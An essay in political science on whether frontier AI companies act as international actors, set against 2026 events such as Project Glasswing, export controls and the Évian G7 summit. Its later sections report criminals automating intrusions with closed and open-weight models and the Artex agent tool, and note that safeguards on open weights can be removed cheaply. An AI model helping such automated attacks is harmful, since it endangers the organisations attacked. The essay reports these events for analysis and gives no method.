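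Chesterman (2025), a legal scholar in Singapore, makes the broadest claim. *Silicon Sovereigns* argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. Its evidence is mostly about who does the research. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked for 2022. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Around 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about a fifth two decades ago.

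These figures show who builds AI, but not who would prevail if a government wanted it built differently. Chesterman also compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army and, by his account, controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. He accepts that modern companies have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison supports both sides. The British Crown took over the company's Indian territories in 1858, much as Waltz would expect. But by then the company had existed for more than 250 years and had conquered and taxed much of India, so a theory that left it out would explain little of eighteenth-century Indian politics.

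The word "sovereign" is confusing in this literature because it does not always have its legal meaning. In international law, a sovereign state has supreme authority over a territory and its people, and other states recognise that authority. No AI company has such authority. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls developers "sovereigns of intelligence", meaning that they control capabilities on which governments and citizens depend. That control is real, but a government may be able to take it away, and a company that needs a government's permission to operate is not sovereign.

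Companies can be international actors without armies or territory. Iceland has no army, and the Holy See continued to exchange ambassadors with states between 1870 and 1929, when it had no territory. The lack of armies and territory does show that companies are not great powers, but Nye and Keohane never said they were.

### Actor or instrument

A company that carries out its government's wishes is an instrument, however large it is. To count as an actor it needs three things:

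1. Aims of its own. It wants something that its home government has not asked for, or does not want.
2. Means of its own. It can act without borrowing a government's money, legal powers or forces.
3. Effects that no government ordered. Something happens abroad that would have gone differently if the company had chosen otherwise.

IBM fails the first condition in the French case. An arms manufacturer that sells only what its government approves usually fails the third. Elon Musk's company SpaceX meets all three in Ukraine. *Corporate Geopolitics* (Csernatoni, 2025) recounts that Musk supplied Starlink satellite internet within days of Russia's invasion in 2022, and that Ukraine's army came to rely on it. Months later he declined to maintain the service for a Ukrainian drone mission, a decision by one person about a military operation against a great power.

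Companies can meet the conditions more easily in some countries than in others. Csernatoni reads the Chinese government's crackdown on Alibaba as a sign that no company in China can rival the Communist Party. The argument that AI companies are international actors therefore applies mostly to American ones.

Meeting the conditions would not refute Waltz either, since he accepted that states are not the only actors. To refute him, companies' independent choices would have to change how the great powers stand in relation to one another. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on whether companies meet the conditions and whether their choices have this effect.

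### Choosing who could use Mythos

When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, it set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access. They included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with about forty others that build or maintain widely used software. Anthropic wanted the organisations to repair weaknesses before attackers with similar models could find them.

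Anthropic wanted to limit the harm its model could do and, no doubt, to gain a reputation for doing so. It had the means to act on its own because it had built the model and ran it. No American law required it to hold the model back or specified who could use it. Its choice of partners had effects well beyond the United States, because it influenced whose software got repaired first. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that the model shocked all the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, by showing how vulnerable their military, government and private systems were.

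This is the clearest case of a frontier developer acting on its own, but Anthropic did not keep the choice for long. In June the Trump administration put export controls on the company's latest models, which Traders Union's *G7 summit brings AI chiefs into policy talks on sovereignty and security* names as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls gave the government a say in which foreigners could use the models. This fits Waltz's view that companies are free only as long as governments allow it.

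What the company did in the months before the government acted still had lasting effects. The partners kept the repairs they had made, and foreign governments had learned that an American company could find weaknesses in their defences. If AI capabilities change every few months and governments take as long to respond, a company can make important decisions before they do, without ever winning a dispute with one.

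### The G7 summit at Évian

A few days after the export controls, on June 17, the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Évian, France. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat beside President Macron. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders. He, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang each posed with Macron, sitting in a chair normally used by a president or prime minister. Axios concluded that the companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states".

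Being seated with leaders at a summit is poor evidence that companies are international actors in their own right, because governments invite people they want something from or want to be seen with. By Kirton's account, this was the second time in the G7's history that business representatives had joined a formal leaders' session. The first was in 2011, when internet executives attended the Deauville summit. The European Union later passed strict laws on data protection and digital markets over the objections of some of the largest internet companies.

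Hassabis asked for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Altman for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Companies that sell worldwide would prefer one set of rules to many, so the executives were pursuing an aim of their own. *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, linked the standards to continued access to frontier models. The other governments needed that access most, but the export controls had just shown that the companies could not promise it.

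Altman seems to have understood this, since he told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company that would be subject to US law and warned them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings recommends that governments accept the standards proposal and make it enforceable, because voluntary standards amount to suggestions. The model is international banking standards, which national regulators enforce. The companies could propose a standards body, but only governments could make its standards enforceable.

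Europe's reaction also fits the state-centric view better than the seating plan does. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) describes growing calls in Europe for technological sovereignty, driven by worry about the United States' dominance of the industry. The Europeans were thus counting Anthropic and OpenAI as part of American power. An analysis by Emanuele Rossi, summarised in IANS's *AI Power Shift* (2026), describes the allies' problem as one of predictability, because they may come to depend on technology that private companies own and that Washington can cut off on its own. An ally in that position has to worry about the decisions of both the companies and Washington, and a theory of states alone describes only Washington's.

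### Publishing results on encryption

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography bases encryption on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because they expect quantum computers to break older methods. One paper describes a new attack, a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

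A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the new American encryption standards, though they expect the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026). On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Intelligence agencies have often kept knowledge of this kind secret, sometimes with a company's help. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM kept the method secret because the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it were published. Academics found and published it around 1990. British intelligence invented public-key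 cryptography, the basis of secure communication online, in the early 1970s and did not acknowledge this until 1997.

Anthropic published its four papers, whereas IBM had stayed silent, and every government could read them at the same time. This decision is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because university researchers have published attacks on encryption for decades without anyone calling them geopolitical actors. Publication also doesn't show that the US government objected, and three of the four papers were reassuring.

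The way such knowledge is produced has changed. A university team may find one important attack in a career, while a developer with a sufficiently capable model can look for them whenever it chooses. Each time it finds one, it has to decide whether to publish the result, tell its government privately or keep it secret. In Strange's terms, this is power over the knowledge structure, and it directly affects security. That same week, US officials urged a faster move to new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about methods now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). If a developer's model made a discovery like that, the developer's decision whether to publish it could affect the balance between great powers.

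### Rules that cross borders

Developers also write rules that people in many countries have to follow. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued similar policies within eight months. Separate usage policies prohibit customers from using a model for purposes such as developing weapons. Neither kind of policy depends on a treaty, and a user in Brazil or Japan faces the same restrictions as one in California.

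*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defines governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, which also means enforcing them, resolving disputes and holding violators to account. AI developers clearly set rules, and they enforce them by monitoring use and closing accounts. They are much weaker at resolving disputes, because a customer who thinks a decision is unfair mostly has to appeal to the company that made it. The company can also rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient.

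Some of this enforcement is directed at people working for foreign states. Newman describes a September 2026 threat report in which Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target US Navy warships. The report also covers a China-based user who had used Claude to advance work on an undersea weapons system. Newman argues that AI companies are taking on work that intelligence and defence agencies used to do.

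Anthropic had already gone beyond acting against individual misuse in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China, wherever those companies were based. US law did not require this, and it is about as close to a private foreign policy as a frontier developer has come. But the US government also wanted to keep advanced AI from China, so this case does not show a company pursuing a different aim from its government's.

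A company can also enforce its rules only on models it controls. A user whom Anthropic bans can download an open-weight model instead. Ball notes that developers of such models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards at little cost. Excluding people from the best models matters much less once they can get a model that is good enough for their purpose for free.

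Ball expects the practices of leading developers to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, and legislation has begun to make this happen. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law lets each developer decide much of what its framework contains, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules.

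## The case that states and companies hold power jointly

In his 2021 technopolar thesis, Bremmer described a contest between governments and technology companies. He revised the thesis in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, arguing that the two are fusing in the United States, so asking which will contain the other misses the danger.

Scholars had reached related views by other routes, some of them decades earlier. They agree that states and companies each control things the other needs, so neither can do much alone, but they disagree about how the two relate. States and companies may bargain as separate parties, a government may use companies as tools, companies may steer a government, or public and private authority may be so mixed that the two can no longer be separated. These views lead to different expectations about what happens when a company and a government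 want different things.

### Bargaining on three sides

After describing her four structures of power, Strange studied multinationals in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya with John Stopford of the London Business School. In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), Strange, Stopford and Henley call modern diplomacy triangular. Governments still bargain with one another, but they also bargain with companies, and companies bargain with one another.

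In *The New Diplomacy*, the book's opening chapter, Stopford and Strange argue that states now compete more for the means to create wealth at home than for territory. Companies control many of those means, so governments have to court them. In *Revisiting Rival States*, Stopford (2005) recalls that by the late 1980s governments were offering companies generous incentives and had become much less suspicious of them.

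Part of this argument is out of date. Russia invaded Ukraine for territory, and governments want AI for their armies as well as their economies. But they need the companies just as much for military AI as for economic uses, so the triangle still applies.

A project in Abu Dhabi involved all three kinds of bargaining. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies agreed with G42, an Emirati AI company, to build a one-gigawatt group of data centres called Stargate UAE. The American and Emirati governments negotiated a framework for AI cooperation that month, since the chips needed American export licences. G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser, so it is hard to say whether the American companies were dealing with a company or a government. Bargains between companies can be just as complicated. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes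 with it.

The side that can more easily walk away from a bargain tends to do better, and which side that is can change after the deal. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described such a change in 1971 as the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand good terms before it digs, because it could dig elsewhere. Once it has spent money on the mine, it cannot move the mine, and the host government can raise the company's taxes.

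A data centre is like a mine in this respect, but a trained model is not, because a company can copy the model's parameters to another site. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a host that antagonises its supplier may end up with an obsolete data centre. The Emirates will probably gain less leverage over the companies they host than the mining countries did.

### Using private networks as levers

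Triangular diplomacy treats companies as parties to a bargain. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) focuses more on companies as points where a government can apply pressure. It builds on Strange's idea of structural power and adds an account of how networks grow.

Networks of finance and communication tend to form around a few hubs, because new users join where most others already are. Businesses build the hubs to make money, usually with no political purpose. Many of the hubs are in the United States because American companies led the innovation of recent decades. A government with authority over a hub can then use it in two ways:

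- The panopticon effect: the government obtains the information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.
- The chokepoint effect: the government cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it.

SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, shows how states and companies can come to hold power jointly. European and American banks created it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions were using it to send more than 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had built a hub that governments could use. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, after heavy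 American pressure.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. They found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. When hubs are spread over several countries, the governments have to act together to use them.

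Chips are mainly a chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines that print their circuits. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia. It can restrict TSMC's sales through the rule on American equipment that cut off Huawei, but it needed the Dutch government's help to keep ASML's best machines out of China. The panopticon effect is weaker. A licence application shows the Commerce Department who wants to buy chips, but the department gets no data from the chips about how they are later used. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report at least their location.

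The panopticon effect is stronger with cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. The provider knows who its customers are and how much computing power they use, and it may hold their data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trains a large AI model.

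Cloud computing can also be a chokepoint, and it can be used faster than chip exports because a provider can close an account at once. But American export law covered shipments of goods more clearly than remote access, so for years Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. This fits Farrell and Newman's point about institutions, since Washington had authority over the providers but no clear rule to apply.

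Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. On Farrell and Newman's account, this gives Washington a great deal of power over everyone else. But Segal thinks the companies could also cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes, for example. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, allows for this by defining weaponized interdependence as something any "actor" can exploit.

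In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. No government had ordered it to. Farrell and Newman explain well how a state can oblige a hub to act, but they say less about a hub that acts on its own.

The argument also works less well for AI models than for chips. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure, because buyers can switch suppliers. Only a few companies sell access to frontier models, but many offer slightly weaker ones. A government that blocks access to the best American models may therefore mostly send customers to Chinese ones.

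### How companies shape what states want

So far the government has had aims of its own. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist, asks where those aims come from. Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), sets out what he calls a liberal theory of international politics. "Liberal" here has nothing to do with left and right, and the theory applies to dictatorships as well. It has three assumptions:

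1. The basic actors are individuals and private groups, which have their own interests and organise to pursue them.
2. A state represents some part of society, and officials define what the state wants by that part's interests.
3. What states do depends on how their aims fit together or clash.

Moravcsik describes the state as "not an actor but a representative institution constantly subject to capture and recapture". He uses the phrase "transmission belt" for the process by which the demands of people at home shape a government's policy. Neoclassical realists later used it for almost the opposite process, in which international pressure shapes that policy. Realists think differences in power explain most of what states do, and Moravcsik thinks differences in aims do. He points out that weaker sides have sometimes prevailed because they cared more about the outcome, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

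Two parts of the theory apply directly to AI companies. The first is that a firm hoping to dominate the world market has reason to seek subsidies and protection at home when fixed costs are high, production gets cheaper with scale, and few firms can supply the product. Frontier AI fits this description closely. The second is about political representation: if a political system gives some groups much more influence than others, those groups can use the government for their own ends and leave everyone else to bear the costs and risks.

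AI companies try to influence the American government. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. The companies therefore press the government in different directions, and it matters which of them the government listens to.

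American policy on AI also changed in a way that Moravcsik explains better than Waltz does. President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The governing coalition had changed that week, but the distribution of power between the United States and China had not. This does not prove that companies caused the reversal, because Trump's advisers may have sincerely believed that rules would help China win. An AI company that wants fewer rules and an official who fears China will recommend much the same policy, so it is impossible to tell from the policy alone which of them mattered.

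The theory becomes circular if the only evidence of a company's influence is that the government did what the company wanted. A fair test would record what each company asked for before the government decided, then check how often the company got it when its competitors or the security agencies asked for something else.

### Hybrid sovereignty

Descriptions of bargaining, leverage and lobbying between states and companies depend on being able to tell the two apart. Swati Srivastava, a political scientist at Purdue University, questions that distinction in *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022). She argues that states have often exercised sovereignty together with private organisations, from the East India Company to the military contractor Blackwater, although people usually imagine it as a single public authority. Some of these relationships rest on formal contracts, while others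 are informal or hidden.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, extend the argument to AI. They distinguish sovereignty *over* AI, where a state asserts authority over the companies, from sovereignty *through* AI, where it uses their technology to govern. The European Union does both. Its AI Act regulates developers, and its Digital Services Act relies on large platforms to help regulate what happens on them.

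"Sovereign AI", as many governments call AI that they control themselves, also involves both state and company power. India has declared that it must have its own. Nvidia promotes the idea and defines it as a country's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. But that infrastructure usually contains Nvidia's chips. A government that buys them depends less on foreign AI services but more on a foreign chip designer, which depends on American export licences.

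Srivastava and Bullock expect both cooperation and conflict between states and companies to continue, without companies replacing states. This is probably right, but almost any event would be consistent with it.

### The company-states

Chartered trading companies are the best historical test of mixed authority. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call them company-states in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) because they combined a company's structure with the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, and the Dutch parliament chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602. European rulers wanted power and trade on the other side of the world but could not afford to pursue them directly. Investors put up the money, and in return the rulers gave each company a monopoly and some of the state's authority.

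Chesterman's comparison between these companies and today's technology companies leaves out how much more the company-states could do. AI companies lack several things they had:

- Armed force. By the early nineteenth century the English company had more than 150,000 soldiers.
- Territory and taxes. From 1765 it collected the land revenue of Bengal, so it could pay its army without asking Parliament or its customers.
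- Delegated public powers. The Dutch company could build forts, appoint governors and make treaties east of the Cape of Good Hope.
- A legal monopoly. Their home governments kept domestic competitors out, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to compete with one another.
- Distance. A letter from London to Calcutta took about six months, so a governor could start a war before anyone at home heard of it.

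Government officials can visit an AI company within hours, so distance gives it little independence from the state. Officials may not understand what they find there, which gives the company some independence, but less than distance would.

The Dutch company failed first. War with Britain in the 1780s ruined it. A new Dutch government took it over in 1796 and let its charter expire at the end of 1799. Britain took much longer to end the English company. In 1767 Parliament required it to pay the government £400,000 a year. When it ran short of money a few years later, the government lent it £1.4 million and imposed new rules in the Regulating Act of 1773. The India Act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after the Indian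 rebellion, and the company dissolved in 1874.

Phillips and Sharman attribute the decline partly to the rising cost of war, which consumed the companies' profits, and partly to a sharper distinction between public power and private business. Even so, 85 years passed between the Regulating Act and the takeover. For most of this period, the British government shared in the proceeds of the company's conquests and had little wish to stop them.

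AI companies may be harder to end than chartered companies in one respect. A government can refuse to renew a company's charter when it expires. No government granted OpenAI the right to train models, so none can let that right lapse. To intervene, a government would have to pass a law, use an existing power in a new way or buy a stake in the company.

### Fusion from two directions

Bremmer thinks the United States and China are converging from opposite directions. Chinese companies serve the Communist Party's goals, while a few American companies and their leaders have growing influence over public policy. He attributes the American change to new technologies such as AI, which need state support to grow, and to rivalry with China, which has raised the rewards for being close to the government. Apple and Tesla, which relied on open markets, have fared worse than Microsoft and Palantir, a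 data-analysis company with many military customers.

Bremmer's main example is Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over the federal government while keeping control of his companies. Bremmer fears a "hybrid Leviathan" that uses public institutions to benefit a small technology elite.

A few weeks after Bremmer published this, Trump and Musk fell out, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Trump didn't carry out his threat either, and the government kept using SpaceX. "Mutual dependence" seems to describe this relationship better than "fusion", because each side could do the other serious damage.

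The armed forces and AI companies have also moved closer together. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Bego (2026) calls the trend "patriotic tech" in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

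Bego warns that the companies and the armed forces are becoming dependent on each other. For now, the Pentagon looks like the more dependent side. Its awards to frontier developers are capped at $200 million each, while large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Losing a contract of that size would hardly affect Google's budget, but the Pentagon would have few other suppliers of a comparable model. The balance could change if investors lost confidence in AI. Bego expects that governments would then come under pressure to support the market. A company that needs a rescue can't easily refuse the government's conditions, as the East India Company found.

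The close ties that make a company useful to Washington can also weaken American influence abroad. When other governments see American companies working with the American military, they look for suppliers they trust more.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Party set up a commission under his leadership to run it. The National Intelligence Law of the same year requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Segal counts the stability of the Chinese state's relationship with companies among China's advantages in AI, because Washington's relations with its own companies are much less predictable.

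The results of China's military-civil fusion policy appear to lag behind its aims. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on China, argued in 2021 that officials in Washington exaggerated how far the fusion had gone. State-owned arms makers had a protected position, and private companies struggled with security clearances and closed procurement. There have since been signs of progress. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. But a year later the Cairo Review still found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the military industry.

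### Government shares in AI companies

Government part ownership of AI companies would be the most literal form of joint power. In early June 2026 news outlets reported that the Trump administration was discussing taking a stake in OpenAI, though the two sides had not settled the details (Chen, 2026). A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. According to Moon (2026), Sam Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5 per cent too.

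A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the proposal was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. On July 6, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. OpenAI's talks were still preliminary at that point, and it is unclear what has happened to the proposal since.

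A 5 per cent stake would give the government money but very little control. The government already owns about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, bought for $8.9 billion, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It gained far more control over US Steel in 2025 with a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

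OpenAI might also gain more from the deal than the government, because a government that owns shares in a company loses money when it regulates that company harshly. The talks took place while Washington was delaying new models for security reviews and had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Altman's stated reason is that the public should share in the profits from AI, and he may well mean it. But the East India Company's history is a reason for caution. The £400,000 a year it paid the British government gave ministers an interest in the company's success before they had much say in how it behaved.

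### Who gets their way

The claim that states and companies hold power jointly predicts very little by itself, because it fits any outcome of a dispute. The company can be called the junior partner if the government prevails, or the government can be called dependent on the company if it loses. Except for hybrid sovereignty, the separate arguments predict more, because their predictions rest on things an observer could check before a dispute begins.

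| Argument | Who should prevail | What to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular diplomacy | The side with better alternatives | Other suppliers, customers and locations |
| Weaponized interdependence | The state with authority over the hub | Where the hub is, and what the law lets the state order |
| Moravcsik's liberal theory | The groups that the government represents | What each group asked for, and its access to officials |
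| Hybrid sovereignty | No clear prediction | The formal and informal ties between the two |

When Washington put export controls on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, it had authority over the company and a law to use, so Farrell and Newman would have expected the controls to take effect, which they did. The government then lifted them after what NBC Palm Springs calls intense negotiations, and by early July the models were available again. Farrell and Newman's argument does not explain why the government lifted the controls. The government may have wanted something that Anthropic could offer, or American customers and investors may have put pressure on it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what each side gave up.

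The case suggests that jurisdiction and law determine what a government can do to a company, domestic politics affects whether it wants to, and each side's alternatives affect the terms they agree on. These arguments all depend on the company or the government still having something to withhold. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its ability to cut users off, and its government loses the chance to do so through the company.

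## The case that power is spreading to small groups

Anyone can obtain open-weight models, including people whom no company or government would knowingly supply. Criminal groups, armed groups, hobbyists and open-source communities could gain power this way. Most hobbyists and open-source programmers mean no harm, but criminals can use the software they publish.

Small groups pose a different problem for great-power theories than large companies do, because governments may not know who is in them. In Mearsheimer's theory, states are unsure of one another's intentions but always know who the other states are. A government also knows where OpenAI is, who runs it and what it owns, so it can make threats that the company has to take seriously. To deter a criminal gang, a government has to find out who its members are and then threaten something they value. That is hard to do when there are a great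 many gangs and a single one may have ten members in four countries.

### Rosenau, Nye and Cronin

James Rosenau, an American political scientist, argued in *Turbulence in World Politics* (1990) that world politics had split in two. In the older state-centric world, fewer than 200 states pursue security and can resort to armed force. The newer multi-centric world consists of hundreds of thousands of other actors, such as companies, ethnic groups and protest movements. They mostly want autonomy, and their last resort is to refuse to cooperate. Rosenau thought cheap electronics and people's growing ability to analyse events and organise had helped create this second world.

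Rosenau's second world includes both Google and a gang of five, so it is too broad to explain what is distinctive about small groups. He also wrote before many gangs could break into a hospital's computers from another continent. A group that can do that has a stronger last resort than refusing to cooperate.

Nye and Keohane had argued in 1971 that state-centric theories predict badly. In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye distinguished power transition, in which one state overtakes another, from power diffusion, in which more events fall outside the control of all states, even the strongest. He attributed diffusion mainly to falling costs. Computing power became a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and the start of this century. In a 2010 paper on cyber power, he listed the advantages individuals have online: they need little money to start, can hide who they are, and have much less to lose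 than governments do. He expected power to remain unequal, with governments still the strongest actors.

In *Power to the People* (2019), Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, draws on the history of dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle to ask which technologies help small groups most. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and miners and builders wanted it. In 1880 Russian revolutionaries used it to bomb the tsar's Winter Palace. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1949, and guerrillas on several continents later took it up because it was cheap, sturdy and easy to use.

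Cronin concludes that small groups seldom use the most advanced technology of their time. They prefer technology that is cheap, easy to obtain and hide, simple to use, and easy to combine with other inventions. Governments that watch only each other's best weapons can therefore overlook what small groups are learning to do. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because governments kept the technology closed, whereas dynamite was sold openly.

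Open-weight models fit Cronin's description closely, since they are free, adaptable and usually some way behind the best models. But software is harder to control than explosives, because people can copy a model without going through a factory or a shop. When Britain tightened its law on explosives in 1883, during a bombing campaign by Irish nationalists, it could inspect the factories that made them and the shops that sold them.

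### How long a restriction lasts

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Running a copy also costs far less than training the model did. By a common approximation, training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, processing a billion tokens takes about 1/45,000 of the arithmetic that training took. A billion tokens is the length of several thousand novels, so a group could do a lot with a model it could not have afforded to train.

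The largest open-weight models still need a server with several expensive chips. But the research institute Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Because copies are permanent and cheap to run, a developer can keep a capability from small groups only until someone publishes a comparable model. The lag between the best closed models, whose weights are not released, and the best open-weight models roughly measures how long that takes. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, open models took more than sixteen months to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, doing so in July 2024. DeepSeek matched GPT-4o in about seven months. More recent estimates depend on what the tests measure. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those whose questions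 are private.

| What the tests cover | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

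The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general capability, because developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not. For attacks on computers, the October figure is the latest and most relevant. It is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

If the same lag applied to Mythos, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, an open-weight model with similar skills would have appeared by about November. This estimate is rough because few people may use Mythos, so outsiders cannot easily test it. Still, it suggests that withholding a model delays wider access to such skills by months rather than years.

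Those months are useful if defenders fix their software in time, as Anthropic hoped the partners in Project Glasswing would. But a fix protects people only after they install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn a web browser's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

The lag also matters less when attackers can use closed models. In July 2026, Lawfare described how a single hacker had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Other criminals steal access or buy it from illegal resellers. In these cases the developer still has some control, because it can close the account once it notices the misuse.

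### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. By late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses AI was helping to find.

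Three weeks later the assessment had changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using free software, originally written to test defences, that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy and so fairly easy to detect, at least for now.

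The best-documented tool is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer released for free in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) summarises what the FBI had learned by November 13. Artex can work with almost any language model, and attackers mostly ran it on Chinese ones. It let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Both criminals and states used it, and investigators linked it to attacks on banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan.

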